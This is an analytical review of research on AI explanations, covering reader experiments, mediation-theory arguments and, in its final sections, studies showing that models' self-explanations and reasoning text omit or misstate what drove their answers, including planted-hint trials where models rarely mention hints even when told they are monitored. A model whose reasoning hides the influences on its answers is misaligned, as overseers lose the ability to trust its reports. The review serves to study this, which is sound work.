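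Explanations helped most when participants said they could not solve a problem. In that group, 46.7% of judgments were correct with the answer alone and 58.9% with the reasoning text. Among participants who said they already knew the answer, 80.0% of judgments were correct without any explanation and 63.6% with the reasoning text. These subgroups are too small to establish that explanations harm people who know the subject, but a long derivation could plausibly lead them to abandon a correct opinion in some cases.

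### Finding a planted mistake

Deciding whether an answer is right doesn't require finding the mistake in a wrong one. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the format of a model's reasoning helps people do that. They recruited 50 participants from university courses and had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logical problems in six formats:

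- a direct answer, with no request for reasoning;
- plain step-by-step reasoning;
- several separate attempts, with the majority answer;
- a plan, followed by its execution;
- a series of smaller questions;
- a general template, applied to the problem.

The researchers started with 140 problems and kept the 27 that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, so that no format would look bad just because it had led to wrong answers. They then planted one error in some of the texts. Each participant worked on three problems, one about the structure of the reasoning, one about errors and one about trust, and saw each problem in all six formats.

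| Format | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a correct text | Would rely on it (1–5) | Voted most useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 3.32 | 3 |
| Plain steps | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 4.04 | 11 |
| Several attempts | 30 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 3.37 | 0 |
| Plan | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 3.88 | 13 |
| Smaller questions | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 3.52 | 11 |
| Template | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 3.54 | 7 |

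In every format, people flagged more than nine in ten of the texts with errors, so they were good at sensing that something was wrong. The formats differed in whether people could say *where*. Participants found the planted error in 21 of 24 texts with plain steps but in only half of those with a plan. (Lim and colleagues report higher percentages because they leave out people who missed the error or could not decide where it was.)

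The researchers conclude that people prefer structured formats although plain steps help them more. The evidence for the preference is weaker than the evidence for the benefit, since the plan got only 13 votes for most useful and plain steps got 11. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, participants chose plain steps most often, with 16 votes, so their judgment on this point largely matched what helped them.

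The researchers also warn that the formats people like cause false alarms, but they base this on five cases against two. They report no significance tests or effect sizes for any of the comparisons. Even the large gap in finding errors comes from very few texts, since most formats had only six with a planted error. If the errors in the plain-step texts happened to be easier to spot, that format would seem more effective than it is.

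Trust ratings varied even though every answer in that part of the study was correct. On average, people were more willing to rely on plain steps than on a direct answer. Calculated from the published means and standard deviations, the difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. This preference is partly sensible, because visible steps give a reader something to check. But the plan also made people less inclined to check. On a scale from 1 ("I would definitely verify it") to 5 ("I would not verify it"), the average was 1.84 for a direct answer and 2.64 for a plan. People were least inclined to verify the plan, even though they had found only half of the planted errors in that format.

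The format probably explains part of this, since a plan looks orderly even when the steps under it are wrong. It can't explain all of it, because each format came from a different prompt, so the content varied too. In every format, participants also agreed only weakly about which step mattered most to the answer.

### What people type next

Participants in these experiments knew their task was to judge. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied what people do when nobody has asked them to judge. They collected 489,283 exchanges from real chatbot conversations and used a language model to classify the user's next message. In about three-quarters of the exchanges, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these cases, and continued without doing either in the rest.

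In conversations where people were looking for information, reasoning text in the record was associated with disputing the answer rather than asking for support. If reasoning text simply made people more likely to agree, we would expect less resistance. This doesn't show that the reasoning caused the disputes, because people may use reasoning models for harder questions, and harder questions get worse answers. Continuing the conversation without challenging an answer also doesn't mean that someone believed it, because they may have checked it elsewhere.

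By contrast, when people requested technical help, expressions of uncertainty tended to lead them to ask for support rather than dispute the answer. Similarly, with the relief map in the museum workshop, signs of doubt led people to ask what the algorithm's output was based on. A designer who wants readers to ask about the basis of a model's output might do better to show where the output is uncertain than to add more reasons for it.

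Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, while only 1.33% contained a written web address. Most of these appeals made the answer look supported by evidence but gave readers nothing they could inspect.

People can sometimes test the model itself. In *Trust in Transparency*, an interview study, Sunny (2025) let seven people submit applications to a simulated loan system. One of them noticed that the system approved an income of 30,000 and refused 25,000, and also complained that an explanation "didn't reflect what the system actually did". The participants came from the researcher's neighbourhood and circle of friends, so the study can't establish much. But this participant was clearly responding to information about the model, obtained by changing the inputs, which an applicant with a single refusal letter can't do.

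### Highlighted words and written reasons

Explanations are hardest to make both accurate and usable when a model relies on different evidence than a person would. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, studied this problem using fake product reviews. Software can detect many of them, but genuine and fake reviews use much the same words, so the words that influence a classifier often mean little to a shopper.

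The researchers first interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews. People looked for signs such as a lack of personal detail, an inconsistent story, or writing that sounded like an advertisement. The researchers turned these signs into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified each review and explained why in everyday language. They also took explanations from another classifier, which highlighted the words that had most affected its score. They then showed 166 online shoppers six reviews with both explanations side by side and asked which explanation was better in various respects.

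Shoppers strongly preferred the written reasons. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written reasons much better), the average was 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for ease of understanding, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision. Shoppers also favored the written reasons on mental effort, with an average of 0.83, though a long text might be at a disadvantage there. The effect sizes ranged from 0.66 to 1.29 standard deviations, where anything above 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

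The separate ratings are less informative than they look. Satisfaction and ease of understanding had a correlation of 0.99, which suggests that people formed one overall opinion and repeated it in each rating. The statistical tests also treated 996 ratings as independent, although each shopper gave six. This makes the results look more precise than they are, but the preference is so strong that correcting the tests would hardly matter.

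A more serious limitation is that shoppers rated whether an explanation *helped them make a better decision* but did not have to make one, so the study did not measure whether explanations improved their decisions. ChatGPT also classified all six reviews correctly, so the study could not test whether its reasons would have been equally convincing for a wrong verdict. There is some cause for concern, because participants in the experiment by Palod and colleagues accepted the most wrong answers with the explanation they found most helpful.

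One of ChatGPT's explanations shows what shoppers were responding to. The review says that a toy was a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. The explanation was that this contradiction makes the story unbelievable. A shopper can assess that reason without knowing anything about ChatGPT, and might reject it, since plenty of parents buy the same toy for a daughter and a son. The reason may have had nothing to do with how ChatGPT reached its verdict, and the researchers say that their instructions did not aim to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. The text that shoppers read was even further removed from that logic, because ChatGPT produced it in a second step from its earlier explanation, without the original review.

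Yet some shoppers took it as an account of the model. One praised it as "a rational and in-depth explanation for the decision". Naveed and colleagues noticed that people often treated an explanation as being about both the review and the AI's reasoning. A loan officer makes the same mistake when they take a fact about the forest for a fact about the applicant.

### Faithful but useless, or useful but unfaithful

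Naveed and colleagues present their results as a dilemma. An explanation may be faithful to the model but so hard to understand that it gives only an appearance of transparency, or it may be clear and convincing but so weakly tied to what the model did that nobody knows whether it is accurate. They regard this as more than an ordinary trade-off because the first kind of explanation has to match the model's computation, while the second has to support the judgment that people must make.

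They propose evaluating explanations for both *model-fit* and *world-fit*. Model-fit is whether an explanation makes the system's decision procedure understandable and open to checking. World-fit is whether it connects the decision to evidence that people can recognise and assess. Testing these separately is a good idea because an explanation such as ChatGPT's could do very well on world-fit while its model-fit remained unknown.

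However, the study does not show that the dilemma is unavoidable, because the two explanations came from different classifiers and differed in both content and medium. A fairer comparison would present the same attribution both as highlighted words and as sentences that make the same claims. Several shoppers asked for something similar, and one suggested a short note beside each highlight explaining its relevance. The researchers also did not measure the faithfulness of the highlights. They relied on the method's reputation, which is risky because faithfulness tests often disagree.

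Still, better writing can't remove the problem entirely. Suppose the classifier relies on small statistical differences in how often fake reviews use words such as "great". An accurate description of this won't resemble the reasons a shopper would give for distrusting a review. Many participants complained that the highlights seemed arbitrary, and the classifier's cues may indeed have been arbitrary. An explanation that talks about contradictions and sales language instead will be more satisfying, but only because it no longer describes how the classifier works.

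In such a case, an unsatisfying explanation can be the more useful one. ChatGPT's reasons, if they are good, are more helpful to a shopper deciding whether to believe the review. But to decide whether to trust the classifier, the shopper needs to know that its verdict depends on the word "great", and knowing this should probably make them trust it less.

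## Whether mediation theory supports the conclusion drawn from it

Reader experiments test particular explanations on particular people. Mediation theory seems to offer something more general, namely a reason to expect *every* explanation to reshape how its user understands the model. In four steps, the reasoning is:

1. Technologies in use mediate between people and the world.
2. An AI explanation that someone reads is a technology in use.
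3. So an AI explanation mediates between its user and the model.
4. So it reshapes how the user interprets the model rather than merely revealing the model's internals.

The argument works only if "mediate" keeps the same meaning throughout, and the causal, selective and constitutive readings each give it a different one.

On the causal reading, to mediate is to change what people believe and do, so Step 1 is a generalisation with exceptions. A loan officer who reads a list of SHAP numbers and finds only what they already knew has used the list, but their beliefs and actions stay the same. Explanations usually do change their readers, but those who think that explanations uncover the model have no reason to object, because an accurate explanation that corrects a false belief also changes its reader.

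On the selective reading, step 1 becomes Ihde's claim that every instrument amplifies some things and reduces others. The conclusion follows and is true, but the argument doesn't need mediation theory. The model is so large that any explanation a person can take in must leave things out. Mediation theory supplies a good vocabulary for describing this.

On the constitutive reading, step 1 must mean that neither the person nor the world has a definite character outside their relation. Verbeek and the philosopher Robert Rosenberger come close to this in a passage that Ritter quotes. They compare intentionality to "a fountain" that gives rise to both subject and object, and deny that it merely links two things that already existed. The conclusion follows from this premise too, but only because the conclusion is the premise applied to AI models. Anyone who doubts the conclusion about a random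 forest will doubt the premise for the same reason.

The argument is most misleading when someone mixes these readings. Fitness trackers and reader experiments make step 1 plausible as a causal claim, but the phrase "rather than merely revealing" in step 4 then suggests there was nothing definite to reveal, which no experiment on readers could establish.

### Whether an explanation is a technology

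Step 2 faces a general criticism of postphenomenology, the tradition that Ihde founded and Verbeek continued. Ritter objects that postphenomenologists do not define technology. They worry that a definition would turn technology into a single thing with an essence, so they study particular devices instead. But they still have to decide which things count as technology and why it deserves its own theory. If everything people use counts, the theory is about mediation by any object.

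It is hard to say whether AI explanations count as technologies. SHAP is software, and an explanation shown as a list on a screen is plausibly a technology too. But a loan officer might instead phone the applicant and say, "It was mainly the length of the loan." If that spoken sentence is a technology, then so is ordinary conversation. If it isn't, the explanation stops being a technology when someone reads it aloud, even though its effect on the applicant may be exactly the same.

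Postphenomenologists can reply that researchers can study something without first defining it, as biologists learned a great deal about living things without agreeing on what life is. That is a good defence of their case studies, but it doesn't support step 2, which requires explanations to belong to the class of things that step 1 is about. The easiest repair is to drop the word "technology" and say that whatever people learn through affects what they learn, which is true but doesn't depend on any philosophy of technology.

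### The generality problem

Suppose one refused applicant receives the real SHAP list for their application, and another receives three numbers that an employee made up. Both lists come between the applicant and the model, and draw attention to some entries on the form and away from others. Ihde's diagram I → (explanation–model) fits both. If all technologies mediate, the argument's premise is as true of the fabricated list as of the accurate one.

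The problem can be put in terms of probability. Suppose an auditor thinks that 80% of a lender's explanations are faithful, and then learns that a particular explanation mediates. If every explanation mediates, the probability of learning this was 1 whether or not the explanation was faithful, so by Bayes' rule:

*P*(faithful | mediates) = (1 × 0.8) / (1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) = 0.8

Knowing that an explanation mediates how an auditor interprets a model does not help the auditor tell whether the explanation is accurate or distorted.

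The premise also doesn't predict the size or direction of an effect. In the experiments on readers, some explanations made people accept more answers, and others barely changed the number. A mediation theorist could have described the opposite results just as easily. By contrast, the hypothesis that most people will read every shaded box on a loan form as a mark against the applicant could turn out to be false.

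The mediation theorist can answer that the theory was never meant to predict. Ritter reports that Rosenberger and Verbeek see it as a way of doing research, in which the researcher studies how people relate to a particular technology, usually through a case study, and then asks what this implies for topics such as knowledge or politics. Similarly, Ihde said in a 2000 interview, reprinted with critical comments in Ivanov's *Experimental Realism and Empirical Idealism in Informatics*, that the more he studied particular technologies, the less satisfied he was with "vast generalizations about technology". On this view, "technologies mediate" is an instruction to examine what a device amplifies, what it reduces and which actions it invites.

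The instruction can be useful because a designer who asks what a single-colour form reduces may notice the missing plus and minus signs before any applicant is misled. But accepting the reply means giving up the four-step argument, since any conclusion about an explanation now comes from the case study. Another case study might find that an explanation had little effect.

Ritter asks how researchers can generalise from one case study if a technology can have several stable uses. Ritter also cites Bosschaert and Blok, who call a case study without a clearly defined method "impressionistic" because it does little to control the investigator's bias. The museum workshop with the four transparencies did more to control bias, since the researchers wrote down their predictions in advance. Researchers could test whether mediation theory is a useful guide for designers by giving Ihde's questions to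 half of a group of designers and checking whether that half foresees more of the mistakes that applicants go on to make.

### A constitutive theory of explanation

In *Emergent, not Immanent*, Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) defend something close to the constitutive reading. They reject three assumptions they attribute to most research on explanation: that the thing to be explained exists inside the model, that people can discover at least some of it, and that explainers and their tools have a negligible effect on it.

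Their alternative comes from the theorist Karen Barad, who drew on the physicist Niels Bohr. When particles pass through two narrow slits, a striped pattern builds up on a screen behind them unless the experimenters measure which slit each particle goes through. Bohr concluded that what people observe depends on the measuring apparatus. Barad extended this into a theory of everything that exists, called *agential realism*. According to Barad, particular practices draw the boundaries between the observer, the apparatus and the thing observed. Outside such practices those boundaries are indeterminate, so the three are not separate things that later interact. Morreale and colleagues conclude that an explanation emerges from a model, a method, a person and a setting together, rather than already existing in the model.

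Verbeek's theory differs from Barad's on the distinction between subjects and objects. Verbeek and Rosenberger keep the distinction, and Ritter quotes them defending it against Latour on the grounds that people do experience themselves as subjects in a world. Barad holds that each practice produces the distinction anew.

The two theories also differ in subject. *Material Hermeneutics* (Verbeek, 2003), a review of one of Ihde's books, distinguishes a weak programme, in which instruments give scientists access to phenomena, from a strong programme, in which instruments help to determine how reality can be present to scientists. Verbeek favours the strong programme, but warns against both a naive realism that leaves out the instruments and a naive idealism that traces knowledge mainly to our ideas about reality. The strong programme mainly concerns how things appear, whereas Barad's claim is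 about what exists in the first place. Someone who starts from Verbeek's premise and reaches the conclusion of Morreale and colleagues has switched theories, although remarks like the one about the fountain make the switch easy to miss.

Much of the evidence in *Emergent, not Immanent* concerns methods that simplify a model. For example, some researchers in mechanistic interpretability replace a network's neurons with components that are easier to interpret, discard the less important connections, and group what remains under labels. Morreale and colleagues warn that the result is "not the model's actual logic but the residue" of these simplifications. The warning is fair and supports the selective reading, but it makes sense only if the model has an actual logic.

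In one of their examples, researchers had grouped several components under the label "Michael Jordan", yet some of those components responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson and air conditioners. This is a good objection to the label because the components' responses don't depend on it. If the components had no properties apart from how people label them, the label could not have been wrong.

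They also appeal to the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi, who argues that human and machine abstractions have no common measure. On this view, someone who looks inside a model may find nothing that a human could represent. That would be a serious problem for explainable AI. But it would mean that the model has a character humans can't grasp, which is different from having no character until humans explain it.

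Even their notation leaves the model alone. They write each situated reading as

δᵢ = D(*M*, *A*ᵢ, *H*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ)

where *M* is the model, *A* the apparatus, *H* the human and *C* the context. The subscripts show that the apparatus, the human and the context vary from one reading to the next, while the model does not. Another formula turns *H* into *H*′, a person changed by the experience, and nothing comparable happens to *M*. The formulas are only illustrations, so they can't carry much weight, but what they illustrate is one model that different people read in different ways. A realist can accept that.

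Their most persuasive point is about meaning. They say there is no stable "edge detector" neuron, only an activation that seems related to edges given prior knowledge and technical conventions. "Edge" is a human concept, and people might never have had it. But a neuron could still respond to edges without anyone having the concept, just as tables had lengths before people invented the centimetre.

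Morreale and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is mainly conceptual and lacks a full empirical case, but they imagine one in which a developer investigates what a music generator has learned about the word "sacred". The developer changes "sacred" to "religious" in the prompt, removes one region's music from the training catalogue, and compares the results. The comparison might show that the generator produces organs and choirs for "sacred" only when the catalogue includes that region's music. This finding would be worth knowing because the comparison could have shown otherwise, and the developer couldn't have made the finding true by interpreting the music differently.

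### What an intervention can refute

The realist's best argument is that anyone can change something about a model, run it again, and find that an explanation was wrong. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), who are not realists of this kind, give a simple example in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*. An urgent-care clinic scores patients with chest pain. An abnormal ECG adds 1 point, raised blood troponin adds 1, being over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. Patients who score 2 or more see a cardiologist the same day.

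A 70-year-old with an abnormal ECG, raised troponin and no other clear cause scores 2.5. The explanation that the decision depended on the patient's age is false, because changing the age to 50 lowers the score to 2.0, which is still enough for the same decision. The explanation that it depended on the ECG and the troponin is not ruled out, because changing either result to normal lowers the score to 1.5, which is not enough. The nurse in the example gives this second explanation.

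Pafla and colleagues hold that understanding is created in use, as people act on a system and see what happens. They call the clinic's rule explainable because staff can change one field and know what the effect will be. But changing the field has the same effect whoever does it, even a nurse who has misunderstood the rule.

They also discuss the objection that views like theirs "confuse cause and constitution". A notebook, for example, may help someone think without being part of their thinking. In reply they point to the Mexican wave in a stadium. The spectators' standing and sitting causes the wave and, over time, also constitutes it. A clinician's understanding of a scoring rule may well be like that. But a wave ends once the crowd sits down, whereas the random forest would have given the German applicant a 70% risk even if nobody had ever asked why.

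A follower of Barad could reply that an intervention is also a practice, with its own apparatus, so it creates a new boundary instead of finding an existing one. People choose what to change, which determines the question they are asking but not the answer. Likewise, in the double-slit experiment, experimenters choose whether to measure the particles' paths but can't choose what appears on the screen.

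This refutes the constitutive reading for claims about what a model does when its inputs change. But the tiny network that two algorithms fitted equally well suggests that not every question about a model has a single answer.

### Ihde's instrumental realism

Ihde's own writings support the realist reading more than the constitutive one. He called his position *instrumental realism*. Its core claim is that instruments make "observable" what had been merely "theoretical" (Ihde, 1991, quoted in Khalili's *From Phenomenological-Hermeneutical Approaches to Realist Perspectivism*). Ihde says that Galileo's observations of the mountains on the Moon, the cycles of Venus, the satellites of Jupiter and the sunspots have all held up. Galileo was right about what was there, even though the telescope transformed what he saw. Valenti's *Imagi(ni)ng Technologies* (2024) accordingly reads Ihde as holding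 that technology enhances what it shows rather than concealing it.

Ihde also uses physical evidence to correct written accounts. Most of the texts about the Vikings' arrival in England came from monks and clergy, who described robbery, murder and burning monasteries. But coins of Danish design soon appeared there, which indicates that the Vikings were also trading. Ihde concludes only that the texts were selective, not that the monks invented the raids. A lender's explanation is a little like the monks' texts, since the lender has an interest in how the story comes across, while the forest's scores for altered applications are more like the coins.

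Ihde does say, in the interview that Ivanov reprints, that he has "no sympathy" with the idea that knowledge is the true representation of an external world. But he was rejecting the camera obscura model of knowledge, and one can reject that model and still accept facts about the world, such as that Jupiter has satellites.

Khalili defends a more cautious realism. Ihde and the philosopher Patrick Heelan thought that instruments let people perceive things such as atoms, but Khalili replies that people infer them. Even reading a thermometer requires an inference. Someone sees that the mercury column is 3 cm long, knows which temperature goes with that length, and concludes that the temperature is 70 degrees. Practised readers don't notice the inference, but they would have to mention it if anyone challenged the reading.

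This is a good account of how people misread AI explanations. A reader who misunderstands what the plus and minus signs mean draws a false conclusion from an assumption they could find and correct, and the forest has not changed.

Khalili accepts that people always know the world through particular instruments and theories. On this view, belief in something unseen is justified when independent ways of investigating it keep producing evidence that fits together. The idea comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who contrasts cells and protons, which passed this test, with phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Ian Hacking had proposed a stricter test, that scientists should be able to use the thing to interfere with something else. Nobody can do that with a black hole, but researchers can do it with the activity inside a neural network. For example, they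 can overwrite the activity of a few neurons to change the model's answer from "Paris" to "France".

Khalili's position combines the selective reading with realism, and it fits AI explanations well. Even Morreale and colleagues say that an explanation gains credibility when different methods repeatedly converge on it. Convergence can mislead if the methods all miss the same things, but it is hard to see why it would matter if there were nothing for them to reveal.

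### Medicine without explanations

In *Rethinking explainability* (2022), Friedrich, Mason and Malone apply mediation theory to medical AI whose inner workings nobody can explain. They argue that explainability is only one feature of how such systems mediate between physicians and patients, and that the decision to use them need not depend on it. This practical conclusion has little to do with whether explanations reveal anything. They also argue that explainability matters more to physicians than to patients, and that its absence doesn't bring a new problem into the physician–patient encounter.

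The argument is right that an explanation is only part of what happens in a consultation. A risk score may change how long a physician spends listening, or whether a patient feels able to refuse treatment, and even a perfect explanation of the score might not change either effect. But being only one part of the consultation doesn't make the explanation unimportant.

How much explanations matter depends on what else could reveal a mistake. Suppose a model that reads chest X-rays relies on a mark left by one hospital's portable scanner, which the hospital uses for its sickest patients. The model does well there but could fail badly at another hospital that uses a portable scanner for everyone. A faithful explanation might reveal the reliance on the mark before the model failed, whereas a physician talking to a patient probably wouldn't notice anything. If the second hospital tested the model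 on its own patients and kept checking the results, it could discover the failure without an explanation, though it might not know the cause.

The claim about patients is also weaker than it looks. Many patients can't follow their physician's reasoning, but they can still ask the physician for reasons and ask another physician whether those reasons are good. If neither physician can say what a model's recommendation was based on, the patient can't check the reasons for it either.

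Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, conclude that designers should let medical practitioners understand how models arrive at their recommendations and engage with them critically, to benefit both practitioners and patients. This requires more than an explanation that physicians find helpful. A convincing explanation about the lungs would only distract them from the scanner mark. Mediation theory can't settle the disagreement, since both sides can accept that the model mediates. They disagree about how valuable an accurate explanation is, which depends on the medical use and the other safeguards.

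### Who is missing from the diagram

Critics also commonly say that mediation theory neglects power and collective structures. In Ihde's diagrams, an "I" relates to a technology and a world. Ritter objects that no individual is a self-dependent atom and that technologies belong to larger systems. The diagram I → (explanation–model) leaves out the bank that chose the baseline and the wording, and the law that required the bank to give an explanation.

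Romele (2024), in *Towards a Hermeneutic Phenomenology of Technology*, calls postphenomenology a failed project, not just an unfinished one. Romele's evidence includes fieldwork at a centre for artificial legs. Philosophers sometimes describe an implant or prosthesis as merging with the body, but the wearers had to manage a socket, a soft liner, extra socks and heavy sweating, and had to change or clean the liner at least three times a day. Romele argues that shared ideas about humans merging with machines closed the gap between body and device. A philosopher who looked only at the device would miss these ideas, or absorb them without noticing.

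Defenders can point to Ihde's second programme, which examined how the same object takes on different roles in different cultures. In one of his examples, people in the New Guinea highlands turned sardine cans left by Australian explorers into elaborate headdresses. He also held that all perception happens within a wider cultural way of seeing. So the theory has room for social conditions, but Romele replies that Ihde's followers have largely ignored this part of it. Others have tried to bring in social conditions from outside the theory. Dusek (2008), in *Ihde's Instrumental Realism and the Marxist Account of Technology in Experimental Science*, adds a Marxist history in which modern science grew out of contact between scholars and illiterate craftspeople.

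Morreale and colleagues pay more attention to power. They ask who can request an explanation, who can contest it, and who must answer for the result. They also warn that transparency means little if the people affected have no way to seek a remedy. An applicant who had a perfectly faithful explanation but no right of appeal would surely agree. Agreeing doesn't require believing that the forest had no definite character until someone explained it.

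### Where the standards come from

Critics also say that mediation theory can't ground norms, because it describes how technologies shape people but doesn't say which kinds of shaping are good. In the 2000 interview, Ihde says that technologies can do very bad things and very good things. Ivanov comments, "And so what?" He wants to know what the good things are.

*Beyond the means?* (2025) traces the difficulty to Ihde's and Verbeek's break with Heidegger. Heidegger thought that the essence of modern technology was to reveal everything, including people, as a stock of resources. This gave him at least a general account of what was wrong with modern technology. According to the paper, Ihde and Verbeek undermine their own normative aims by giving up the idea of such an essence to study concrete technologies.

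According to Ritter, Verbeek answers that philosophers should accompany technologies as they develop and work with designers to make the technologies' influence morally and politically beneficial. This is sensible advice, but it still requires a standard for what counts as beneficial. A better defence is that a descriptive theory doesn't have to provide that standard, just as optics can explain how a lens bends light without establishing what is worth looking at. For a credit notice, the standard can come from the law, which requires the stated reasons to be accurate, and from the applicant's need to correct errors and improve their chances.

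But it follows that saying an explanation reshapes how people see the model is not yet a criticism, since an explanation that corrects a false belief does this too. A critic would have to add that the explanation misled people or led them to do something harmful, and neither claim follows from the theory.

### Accuracy and influence

Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model. Whether an explanation changes its reader depends on how the reader's beliefs and actions differ from what they would have been without it. The two properties are logically independent if all four combinations are possible, and the refused loan can illustrate each. In SHAP's output, the applicant's credit history counted in their favour.

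| | Changes the reader | Does not change the reader |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The applicant reads that their credit history helped, and drops a plan to spend a year repairing it. | A loan officer reads the same explanation but already knew this from testing the forest. |
| **Unfaithful** | The applicant reads that their credit history counted against them, and spends a year repairing it. | The loan officer reads the same false explanation, tests the forest again and ignores it. |

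## How models explain themselves and how accurate they are

A language model explains why it refused a loan the same way it writes any other text, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it processes all the text so far, calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one. The result is a likely continuation of a conversation in which somebody has asked for reasons. Unlike SHAP, the model doesn't test altered versions of the application.

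No step in this procedure examines how the model reached its answer. The explanation may still depend on how the model did so, because as it writes, the model can use results it calculated while processing the earlier text. Or the explanation may only resemble what people usually write when asked for such reasons.

### How Claude added two numbers

The best-known mismatch between a model's explanation and its computation comes from *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found parallel pathways. One estimated the size of the sum, and another worked out only its last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9,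 carry the 1 and then add the tens.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations. It had no such examples when it learned to add in a single step, so it developed its own methods.

Claude described its addition method incorrectly, but anyone who believed the description would still predict Claude's answer correctly, because the method it described and the one it used both give 95. A simulatability test would therefore not detect the error, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi's layer-by-layer standard would.

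One sum can't show how common such errors are. Anthropic also warns that its tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even for short prompts. This limit matters more when researchers fail to find a step than when they find one. In another test, Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number. The researchers found no evidence of the calculation, but it could have happened in the part they couldn't see. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, they found the intermediate step it had written down, so tracing can confirm some explanations.

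### Reasoning text that changes the answer

Reasoning text comes before a model's answer and can affect it, unlike Claude's description of its addition, which Claude gave after answering. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave five models the same reasoning text for each of 100 medical calculations, after removing any statement of the final answer. This raised the rate at which the models agreed from 25% to 66%, and sometimes they agreed on a wrong answer.

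Reasoning text from another model could have a large effect on a model's accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the calculations right with no reasoning text, but only 24% with text from a much smaller model. The smaller model improved from 10% to 26% with GPT-OSS-20B's text.

A model's reasoning text can influence its answer without mentioning everything else that influenced it. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of five fairly small models when they answered directly and when they reasoned first. They looked for features that were active in both cases. Removing these features from the direct run lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing the same number of other features. In a case study, though, some features that mattered never appeared in the words of the reasoning text.

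### Which sentence mattered

Even if reasoning text does contain what the answer depended on, readers may not be able to tell which parts those are. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with simple school maths problems that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had solved correctly. They deleted one sentence from a reasoning text, kept the others, and had the model write a particular later sentence again. If the new version meant something clearly different, they counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one. (Another language model compared the versions, and the researchers left out borderline cases.)

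They then recruited 80 native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree and gave them all the same 50 questions. Each question showed a reasoning text up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to pick the only one of the four whose deletion would change the target. They also saw how the target would begin if that sentence were deleted.

On average, participants answered 29.0% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, nor did people who already knew about reasoning text. Spending longer on a question didn't help either.

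On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but the popular choice was right on only 10 of them (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, but the introduction and results give 40%, which must be correct because no whole number of questions out of 25 comes to 42%.

Accuracy also differed widely between the two models, which the overall average does not show. Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen3's. They clearly understood something about R1, but they did worse than guessing on Qwen3, so whatever they were looking for in its texts tended to lead them away from the right sentence.

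It is less clear that they misunderstood the reasoning. In one of Qwen3's texts, about sheep in three cities, the target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by 4 to get the number in Charleston. The most popular choice was an earlier sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which the calculation needs. But this fact appears again six sentences later and in the problem itself, so deleting the earlier sentence made no real difference, and the test counts the popular choice as wrong. A deletion test on a credit model can miss a low balance in the same way, when a long loan would have led to a refusal anyway.

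Redundancy isn't a full explanation, because the official correct answer, the sentence "Seattle has 20 sheep", also repeated a number the text had already given. Without this sentence, Qwen3 wrote about what to work out next instead of doing the multiplication. The deletion changed the order of the model's steps but removed no information, and the final answer may well have stayed the same.

Levy and colleagues show that people are bad at predicting what a model will write after someone deletes a sentence of its reasoning, even when told that all the others will stay. This limits what readers can learn from reasoning text. To find out whether readers also misjudge which facts an answer rests on, researchers would need to delete every statement of a given fact at once and see whether the final answer changes.

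### Planted hints

Researchers can also plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports 9,154 such trials with 11 models. The trials used multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as a remark that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer.

When the prompt only asked for step-by-step thinking, models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference (21.8%). Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the figure to 100%, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that had none. This instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and, strangely, made models 23.7 points more likely to follow the hint.

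Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and they answered yes in 99.4% of the ordinary trials. The paper concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them. That doesn't follow, because the original question was still in the conversation, and a model could have found the hint by processing the question again when asked.

The 20.7% figure is also hard to interpret because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. When a model ignores a bad hint, not mentioning it leaves out nothing that changed the answer. Mehta identified mentions by searching for words and phrases such as "hint", "notice" and "note that". As the paper describes it, this search would count "I see no hints here" as a report of a hint, which could account for some of the 68.2%.

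*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, over 41,832 runs and counted only cases in which the hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. An earlier study with the same six kinds of hint found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. All such figures are approximate. When Young had previously applied three automatic methods of detecting acknowledgements to one set of 10,276 cases, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

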